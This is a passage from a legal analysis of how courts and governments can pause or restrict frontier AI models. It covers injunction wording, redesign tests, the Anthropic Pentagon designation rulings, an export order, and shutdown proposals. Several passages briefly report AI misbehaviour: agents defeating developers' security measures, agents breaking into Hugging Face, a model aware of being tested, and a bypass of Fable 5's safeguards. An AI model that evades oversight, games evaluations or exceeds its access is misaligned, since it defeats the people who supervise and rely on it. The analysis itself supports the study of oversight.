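A federal court can decide only live disputes, so a judge must dismiss a case once nothing remains to decide. A developer that expected to lose could therefore withdraw its model, ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, and release the model again a month later.

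Courts have a rule, called voluntary cessation, against ending a case this way. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), environmental groups sued Laidlaw, a company whose South Carolina plant had exceeded its legal limit for mercury 489 times. The company came into compliance after the suit began and eventually closed the plant. The Supreme Court still would not dismiss the case, because a defendant that stops voluntarily has to show it is "absolutely clear" that the violation will not happen again, and Laidlaw had kept its permit to discharge waste.

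The Court applied the same rule to the government in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Officials had taken an American citizen off the No Fly List and declared that they would not relist him based on the information they then had. That left them free to relist him later for similar reasons, so the case continued.

A developer's pause would rarely pass this test. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing parts of its work on a model called Astra but would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a month later. If a judge had dismissed a case because of the pause, the plaintiff would have had to start again.

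The training pause that OpenAI cited in response to Florida's motion had the same weakness, because the company's spokesman also said when training would resume (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*).

Keeping a case alive is easier than winning an order, however. In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the government sued a man who sat on the boards of competing companies. The Supreme Court held that his resignation did not make the case moot, but that the trial judge could still refuse an injunction because the government had to show a real danger that he would do it again. California judges likewise refuse an injunction if there is no reasonable probability that the conduct will recur. A plaintiff would therefore want evidence of the developer's plans, such as a new launch date or a promise to customers.

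A developer that wanted to end the case could make a binding promise never to release a certain model or a close copy of it. Nike ended a case this way in *Already, LLC v. Nike, Inc.* (2013), after a smaller shoe company asked a court to cancel one of Nike's trademarks. Nike promised never to sue over the company's existing shoes or close imitations of them, and the Supreme Court agreed that nothing remained to decide. Few AI developers would want to make such a promise, because the next version of a model is usually built on the last.

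If the developer releases an altered model, the plaintiff can argue that the old dispute continues. In 1993 the Supreme Court considered a challenge to a Jacksonville, Florida, program that reserved some city contracts for minority-owned businesses. The city had repealed the program and adopted a similar one, but the Court let the case go on because the new program disadvantaged the challengers in the same fundamental way. The argument can fail, as it did when Robart refused to extend his order to the second travel ban.

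### When a changed product breaks an order

After a judge blocks a model, the developer might release a modified one. Patent law has the most detailed test for whether an order covers a modified product, because companies that lose patent cases often redesign the product and keep selling it.

The leading case concerned digital video recorders. TiVo owned a patent on technology that lets viewers pause and rewind live television. In 2006, a Texas jury found that eight models of EchoStar's satellite receivers infringed it, and awarded TiVo about $74 million. The judge then issued an injunction ordering EchoStar to stop making and selling those receivers and any others "only colorably different", meaning different in appearance but not in substance. The injunction also required EchoStar to disable the recording function within 30 days in all but 192,708 of the receivers already in customers'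 homes.

EchoStar did not disable any of them. Instead, 15 engineers spent a total of 8,000 hours rewriting the software, and EchoStar sent the new version to the receivers. The original software found each video frame by looking for a code at its start, while the new version estimated where the frame would be. The trial judge held EchoStar in contempt under both parts of the injunction, imposed a sanction of about $90 million, and ordered the company to get his approval before trying any other redesign.

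The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, rewrote the test in *TiVo Inc. v. EchoStar Corp.* (2011). A judge must first compare the features the plaintiff used to prove the original infringement with the features that replaced them. If the change is significant, the new product is "more than colorably different" and the plaintiff has to bring a new case. If not, the plaintiff must still prove that the new product infringes. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence both that the change is not significant and that the new product infringes.

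The Federal Circuit threw out the first contempt finding, and with it the approval requirement, because the trial judge had not compared the two ways of finding a frame. But it upheld the second finding and the $90 million by 7–5. The order to disable the recorders listed eight models by number and covered all recording on them, so it applied whatever software they ran. If EchoStar thought the order went too far, it should have appealed or asked the judge to clarify it.

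Judge Dyk, writing for the five dissenters, thought the order to disable the recorders covered only infringing software. He argued that the order was at least unclear, and that a court should not punish a company for disobeying an unclear order. The majority's rule makes a company ask the court first, which suits a plaintiff who fears irreversible harm, while the dissenters' rule gives more protection to a company that has honestly tried to fix its product. The Supreme Court later gave the dissenters' view some support in *Taggart*, when it held that a fair ground of doubt about whether an order bars the conduct rules out civil contempt.

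EchoStar and TiVo settled in May 2011, before the trial judge could decide whether the rewritten software was different enough.

### Applying the test to a new version of a model

*TiVo* does not bind a judge hearing a public nuisance or consumer protection case, but the same method would work. Suppose a judge has blocked a model because it can break into well-protected computers without human help.

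Renaming the model would make no difference, since the feature that justified the order would be unchanged. Retraining would matter only if it greatly reduced the model's hacking ability. Releasing a retrained version that wrote better poetry but hacked just as well would break the order. A complaint that the new version gave dangerous advice about biological viruses would be a new claim, which the judge should not decide in a contempt hearing.

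Filters are harder to judge because their significance depends on the risk the plaintiff proved. A developer might leave the model's weights alone and add software that refuses requests for help with hacking. An effective filter would be a significant change if the plaintiff had proved that criminals could misuse the service, but it would do little about a proven risk that the model might break into computers on its own, because it only screens users' requests.

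The evidence would also be weaker than in *TiVo*, where TiVo could read EchoStar's rewritten code and point to the lines that had changed. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so the two sides would have to test both versions and argue about the results. A plaintiff might have trouble producing clear and convincing evidence from such tests, especially if the developer had withdrawn the old version and controlled access to it.

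EchoStar's good faith was no defense to contempt, though a judge may consider it when setting the penalty. A developer that believed it had fixed its model could therefore still be in contempt. Showing the judge the new version before releasing it would be safer.

The court could order EchoStar to disable recorders in people's homes because the company could still send software to them. The developer of a hosted model has even more control over its product. But a company that has published a model's weights has no control over the copies on other people's computers, so a judge cannot sensibly hold it in contempt for failing to disable them.

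### How to word an order

On September 28, 2026, the day Florida asked for its injunction, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns from its own testing. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If a judge had ordered OpenAI in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the company could have obeyed the order and still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

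A judge could identify the forbidden models in other ways:

| Wording of the order | Would it have covered GPT-6.2 Astra? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "GPT-6.1 Astra" | No | The developer can release the next version |
| GPT-6.1 Astra and any model trained from it | Only if OpenAI built one from the other | The developer holds the evidence |
| Any model with a stated dangerous ability | Yes, if it had the ability | Experts may disagree, and models already in use may have it too |
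| Any model that has not passed a stated test | Yes, unless it had passed | A model can pass and still be dangerous |

An order based on a dangerous ability could define that ability using the companies' own rules. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to attack them largely on its own. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. OpenAI has already applied this standard, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that nobody could understand it.

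The judge would have to copy the definition into the order, because Rule 65 does not allow an injunction to describe the forbidden acts by referring to another document. Copying it would also prevent the company from loosening the order by rewriting its own policy. Even then, the two sides might dispute how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. An order based on that ability in late September would have covered GPT-6 Astra, which the public was already using, so the judge would have had to exempt it or make OpenAI withdraw it.

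A test gives the developer a clearer instruction, because the order could name the test, the passing score and the independent organization that must run it. But a model that passes may still fail in other settings. OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and listed the model's awareness of being tested among the reasons for caution. A developer under a court order would also have a strong incentive to train a model for the specified test.

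An order against "similar" models would be the vaguest. In a 1982 case that both sides in *TiVo* discussed, a judge had forbidden the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to close future meetings "of a similar nature" to one it had unlawfully closed. An appeals court reversed a contempt finding because the order did not explain what made a meeting similar. Florida's request for "independent safety guardrails" has the same defect.

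The order must also define "release". OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. A ban on giving the model to anyone outside the company would also stop those testers, while a ban on public release would still let thousands of employees at selected companies use it. Neither ban would restrict agents that OpenAI runs itself.

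A careful judge might combine several of these approaches. The order could name the model, cover later versions with the same dangerous ability, allow safety testing, and require notice before any replacement. Such an order would be hard to evade, but it would keep the judge involved in the developer's release decisions for as long as it lasted, and many judges would be reluctant to do that.

### An order against one thing an agent does

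A judge can avoid defining a whole class of models by forbidding a particular act. Amazon won such an order against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. Customers could give the Assistant access to their Amazon accounts and have it shop for them. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service.

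On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's Assistant from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Perplexity could still offer its browser and use the Assistant elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal, as Retail Insight Network reported, and vacated it on August 4.

The appeals court decided that Perplexity had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or California's version of it. Both laws apply to a person who "accesses" a computer. The Assistant took screenshots on the customer's machine and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with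 the agent's help.

Amazon also failed to show irreparable harm. It had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract. Its warnings about security did not convince them either. They thought the injunction would needlessly burden an emerging technology.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open claims based on contract or negligence, and accepted that the result might differ for an agent that was more autonomous or that contacted a website directly. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman warned that courts would now have to examine how much each company does for its users, with no clear line between a tool's supplier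 and the person responsible.

A victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have a better case than Amazon, because no customer had asked OpenAI's agents to shop on an account the customer was entitled to use. The court described the Assistant as a tool, not a person. If no user directed an agent, the company running it is therefore the obvious party to hold responsible, though the victim would still have to prove intent.

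Even a narrow order can be short-lived. Perplexity won its appeal 148 days after the injunction, and the suspension meant it did not have to change its product during that time. If it had changed the Assistant, it could have reversed the change with a software update.

### The 3D-printed gun files

All these orders depend on the developer keeping control of its software. The 2018 gun files case is the best guide to what happens without that control.

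Defense Distributed, which Cody Wilson founded in Texas, first posted its files online at the end of 2012. The State Department told it to remove them on the grounds that posting files foreigners could download was a form of weapons export. The company sued in 2015 and failed to win a preliminary injunction, but in the spring of 2018 the government reversed its position and settled. On July 27 the State Department temporarily lifted the restriction, and the company put the files back up the same day.

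Eight states and the District of Columbia sued on July 30, and Judge Lasnik in Seattle granted a nationwide temporary restraining order the next day. In *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2018), he found that the department had probably broken the law by failing to give Congress 30 days' notice. The company was also a defendant, but he directed the order only at federal officials, who had to act as though they had never given permission. That restored the legal ban on posting the files, and the company took them down.

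By then the files had been online for four days, and people had downloaded them thousands of times and reposted them elsewhere, according to the Austin American-Statesman's *3D-printer gun plans proliferate despite court action* (2018). Activists who were not parties to the case opened another website, which they said had more than 100,000 hits and nearly 1.5 terabytes of downloads by 6 a.m. on August 1 (The Washington Times, 2018). The activists wanted to show that the order had failed, so their figures deserve some caution, but nobody doubted that copies were spreading. Josh Blackman, the critic of the Ninth Circuit's travel ban ruling, was one of the company's lawyers.

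The company argued that an injunction was now pointless. Lasnik disagreed and granted one on August 27. Nine of the files were already on the internet, but he did not know how easily people could find them. He reasoned that posting a file on a well-known site could still do harm even if a copy already existed somewhere obscure. Many other files had not been published, including ones the company had yet to design. He also doubted that the company would fight so hard to publish files if publishing them made no difference.

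The government argued that export rules could not protect the states from guns made at home. Lasnik answered that there is no separate "domestic" internet, so a rule against posting the files for foreigners also made them harder for Americans to find. But he acknowledged that the company could still mail or email the files within the United States. Wilson began selling them the next day for as little as a penny and said he already had nearly 400 orders, according to MPR News' *Texan says he's selling 3D-printed gun plans, despite ruling* (2018). He sold only to American customers and could send the files on a thumb drive. The injunction made distribution slower and less public but did not stop it.

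The states won the case in 2019. In January 2020 the government issued new rules that moved the files from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's, and 22 states and the District of Columbia sued again. Another Seattle judge blocked the transfer on March 6, 2020. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, Nelson (2021), writing for a 2–1 Ninth Circuit majority, threw out that injunction because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. He added that Lasnik had been wrong in 2018 to assume otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), part of the Commerce Department, then took control of the files. Its rules still restricted posting them online, so the states' lawsuits had helped keep some restriction in place for almost three years.

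### Copies abroad and rival models

Lasnik's reasons would apply to an open-weight model. Removing it from the best-known download sites would make it harder to find, and an order could stop the developer from publishing improved versions. The model's size may also help the plaintiff a little, because a large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The 1.5 terabytes that the activists reported would amount to only a few copies. A court that acted in the first hours after a release might still prevent much of the spread.

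But a few copies may be enough to make a model widely available, because a company abroad could run one on its own servers and sell access to thousands of people who could never run it themselves. An American judge usually has no power over a stranger in another country who already has the files, and foreign courts rarely enforce American preliminary injunctions. When Sam Altman delayed an open-weight model in 2025 for more safety tests, he explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported.

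An order against a hosted model leaves no such copies behind, but it may send some users to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. OpenAI's safety systems at least flagged the account of Jane Doe's stalker. If he had run a model on his own computer, no company would have had an account to flag or block.

A developer's argument that rival models are just as dangerous would be weak if the plaintiff had sued because the blocked model was the first with some new ability. The argument would get stronger as competitors caught up, and a party can ask a judge to change or end an injunction when circumstances change. If a rival released an equally capable model six months later, the developer could argue that it was losing customers under an order that no longer made anyone safer.

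## What have courts done when the government restricted an AI company?

In 2026 a federal judge in California struck down a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, let the Defense Department keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. The Commerce Department also issued an export order that made Anthropic switch off two new models within hours, before any judge had considered the order.

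As in the 2017 travel ban case, the plaintiffs sued the federal government over an official act. But they wanted judges to lift restrictions on AI, not impose them. The executive branch had already stopped the models or the sales, and the courts considered whether it had acted lawfully.

### The dispute over military uses

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

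Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." The company refused to drop those two limits because it believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier.

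On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits.

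Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic received two formal letters on March 4, each relying on a different procurement law. It had to challenge them in different courts.

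| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Blocked, March 26 | Left in force, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

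### Why Judge Lin lifted the ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Defense Department could stop using Claude whenever it liked. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she asked why the government had gone further. If it was worried about the chain of command, she wrote, it could have changed suppliers. Instead, it barred even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. She concluded that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" for criticizing the government in the press.

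Her injunction restored the situation before Trump's post, much as Judge Robart's order had restored the old visa rules in 2017. It did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic. The injunction protected only the company that had sued, so the Supreme Court's limits on universal injunctions did not prevent it. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and it complied with the order for the next five months.

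On August 27 Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. On the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could then defend itself by proving it would have done the same thing anyway.

Lin relied on the government's own statements to identify its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his four-page memo justifying the designation. Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought Michael was unlikely to have written that if he believed the company might sabotage military software.

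The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government did not dispute this, but its lawyers argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new model before using it.

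This mistake, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked, helped the company win a second constitutional claim. Hegseth had threatened the designation in February, but the government imposed it without first telling Anthropic the factual basis or giving it a chance to object. Lin held that this violated due process, the right the Ninth Circuit had relied on in the travel ban case.

Lin also held that the department had misused section 3252. Congress wrote the law to stop hostile sabotage, not to settle a contract dispute, and it required officials to consider less intrusive measures first. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead.

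Anthropic asked Lin to set aside the designation and issue a permanent injunction. The government cited *Monsanto*, the engineered alfalfa case, to argue that she could not do both. She replied that setting aside the department's actions would leave Trump's directive to other agencies in place. She also refused to delay the injunction for seven days, because the government had not identified any harm from the earlier one. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was likely to appeal.

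### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

The judges in Washington were more cautious from the start. When they refused to suspend the section 4713 designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could still work with other agencies and that defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

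The Defense Department reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in early June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude created a risk covered by the law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

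Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's campaigning and that the designation harmed the company. But he saw no connection between the campaigning and the harm, according to the extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept buying from it. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. It acted only when the company finally rejected the contract term.

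He gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive has acted lawfully. The Supreme Court had also been unwilling to rely on Trump's statements when it upheld the third travel ban. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, concluded that the procurement law did not authorize the designation, so she did not consider the free speech claim.

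Katsas and Lin drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Katsas has a good explanation for why the department stopped buying Claude in February, which is that Anthropic had just turned down its terms. Lin could point out that Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years without anyone at the department calling it a security risk. She also had to explain measures that Katsas did not review, including the ban covering agencies with no military role, and a disagreement over contract terms does not explain those very well.

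The two rulings still conflict, because Lin also found that the narrower section 3252 designation was retaliation. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government had told the D.C. Circuit that her ruling did not help Anthropic there because the designations were separate actions. That argument is fair about the two laws, since only section 3252 requires an "adversary", but less convincing about motive, because Hegseth made both decisions on the same day.

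### How much should judges defer to the military?

The government's supporters argue that commanders need to know their software will work in a war, and that a judge cannot assess this from a courtroom. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

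Anthropic's lawyer answered in May that the department could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the department's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company was willing to let the military choose its own suppliers, but objected to a label that damaged its reputation and drove away other customers. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and the company told Lin that it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

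Courts' deference is easiest to justify when officials decide what equipment soldiers need, but evidence can show whether Anthropic is able to switch off Claude remotely. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could do this after the company responded, which suggests that judges can usefully test some national security claims without making military decisions.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all its active judges. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

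In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force while Anthropic waited.

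### The order that switched off Fable 5

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that day. The British government's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

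Commerce did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought Commerce was probably relying on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover some technical information as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts under these rules as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce can also send a company a letter that immediately requires it to get an export license. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

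Rozenshtein found this legal basis plausible, though its strength depends on what Commerce meant to control:

- **The weights.** These are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers.** Commerce could argue that instructions for a cyberattack are controlled information. This would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.
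- **Any use of the model.** Officials have not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to some remote access.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find.

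Judges would probably defer to Commerce on how dangerous a cyberweapon would be. But experts could test whether the safeguards worked and whether rival models gave the same answers. If rival models did, a judge might ask why Commerce had acted against only one company.

Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied and negotiated. It did not challenge the order in court. By November it was offering the public a later version, Claude Fable 5.2.

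### A customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software for lawyers relied on Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to set aside the order and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). To show irreparable harm, the company argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact".

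Legion had a much better claim to standing than a group that fears a future catastrophe. It had lost a product it used every day, and Anthropic would presumably have restored access if a judge had lifted the order.

Legion's legal claim was harder to establish. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let courts suspend or set aside an agency's action. Legion would probably have needed to show that Commerce had violated the Constitution or had clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The argument that using a hosted model is not an export would help show that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But in 2021 the Ninth Circuit threw out the states' injunction over the 3D-printed gun files because of a similar bar on judicial review.

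Commerce had a large advantage over a private plaintiff who wants to stop a model, because it did not have to prove likely harm to a judge, post a bond, or give the developer a hearing. Once the models were off, anyone who wanted them back had to act. By contrast, the companies that nonprofits are suing in San Francisco can keep releasing models until a judge stops them.

### What if the government approved or used an unsafe model?

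A plaintiff could come closest to repeating the 2017 case if the government itself approved or used a dangerous model. In that case, the plaintiff would not need to find a law that applies to private companies.

**Approval.** Developers do not need a federal license to release a model, so there is no license for a court to suspend. The government's safety reviews are voluntary, so a good result does not give a developer any permission it lacked before. Courts also generally review only an agency's final decisions. Even in the ruling that favored Anthropic, Judge Lin rejected one of the company's claims against five agencies, including NASA, because the records did not show that they had made a final decision.

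Plaintiffs would also struggle to sue the government for failing to stop a model. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts usually cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. A decision to lift an export order would be easier to challenge, since it would give a company permission to do something, but the limits on reviewing export decisions would protect Commerce from lawsuits by the model's opponents as well as its users.

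A suit over a model that an agency uses to make decisions about people would have a better chance. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary restraining order that stopped state officials from using an algorithm to set the plaintiffs' hours of home care. The plaintiffs were disabled people who stood to lose care they needed, so they didn't have to prove that the algorithm might cause a disaster. The department had also failed to properly notify the public about the new method.

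If a federal agency let a frontier model refuse visas or cut benefits, the people affected could make similar arguments, or claim that the agency had denied them due process. They could name the policy and describe their injuries, as the states did in 2017. To stop the agency from using the model on other people too, they would probably need a class action or an order setting the policy aside.

A suit over military use would be much harder. The people in danger might be abroad or might not know that the military was using the model, and judges would be reluctant to interfere, as they were in the case over the Navy's sonar. The developer might be the best plaintiff. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits, the company could have challenged an order that directly bound it. It also had test results supporting its view that Claude was not ready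 to fight autonomously.

Even a successful suit would stop only the government's use of the model. The developer could keep selling it to everyone else, unless the court had suspended a license the company needed. The agency could also adopt a new version of the model or rewrite its policy, as Trump rewrote the travel ban, and the plaintiffs might have to start again.

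## Would a law letting courts pause a model close the gaps?

A law letting courts pause a model would close several of the gaps. It could give judges a legal ground that fits the danger, and it could give evidence from inside the company to an official who is allowed to sue. It could not recall an open-weight model that people had already copied, and it would come too late to stop a sudden release unless it required someone to notify that official beforehand. As of early December 2026, several proposals were under discussion in California and in Congress, but none was law.

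### Anthropic's letter and OpenAI's

In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on October 15, 2026, Anthropic proposed that officials be allowed to seek a court order against any model that a review had found seriously dangerous. Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* that a spokesperson confirmed the letter was authentic.

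*Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the procedure. Independent evaluators would report the dangers they found to the state's attorney general. If a model seemed likely to threaten a catastrophe soon, the attorney general could ask a judge for a pause, and the judge could bar the company from releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further. Leading companies would have to admit outside auditors, paid from a state-run fund to which the companies contributed. Each large developer would also have to publish a risk report at least twice a year.

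The auditors matter more than the published reports, which come out every six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so two important models could appear between reports. An auditor inside the company could learn of a dangerous model while staff were still testing it. The proposal also covers internal use, which an outside plaintiff may never hear about.

Anthropic was less supportive of "kill switches", meaning a legal duty to build a way to shut down a whole model. It agreed that every leading company should be able to do this quickly, but warned that a law focused on shutdowns could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". It preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer. The San Francisco order against the alleged stalker's ChatGPT account was a step of that kind, and it worked because everyone knew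 which account to close.

OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on October 20. It backed shutdown controls and in-house auditors, but not court orders to block risky models.

Anthropic's position is partly self-interested. In June the Commerce Department had used a single letter to make it switch off two models, and a rule requiring officials to persuade a judge first would have protected it. The company has also circulated a draft federal bill that would give the Commerce Department a role like the one Anthropic proposes for California's attorney general.

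### What California's working group proposed

In September, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) had told a group of experts to consider a shutoff, though CBS News noted that it did not require one. The order cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security measures. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) pointed out that this revived part of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

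The state published the resulting report on November 18. Its proposals would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.

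Under this plan state officials would order the shutdown, whereas Anthropic wants a judge to do it. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The report also recommends that developers:

- report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days;
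- disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development;
- demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies so developers could not pick their own. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organization METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. If a judge relies on an auditor's report, lawyers for both the company and the state will want to know who hired the auditor.

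An emergency power also needs a trigger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the questions of what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order it, and whether anyone had tested the procedure beforehand. A company's refusal to act is a fairly clear trigger, but officials would first have to decide that there was an emergency.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". Lawmakers can introduce bills starting December 7. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, wanted Governor Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

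In the week of the report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The proposals in Congress

In July, House members from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the government block unsafe models before release and letting companies challenge the decision in federal court. Congress then left for its pre-election break without acting on the idea.

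Three fuller proposals followed, which Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

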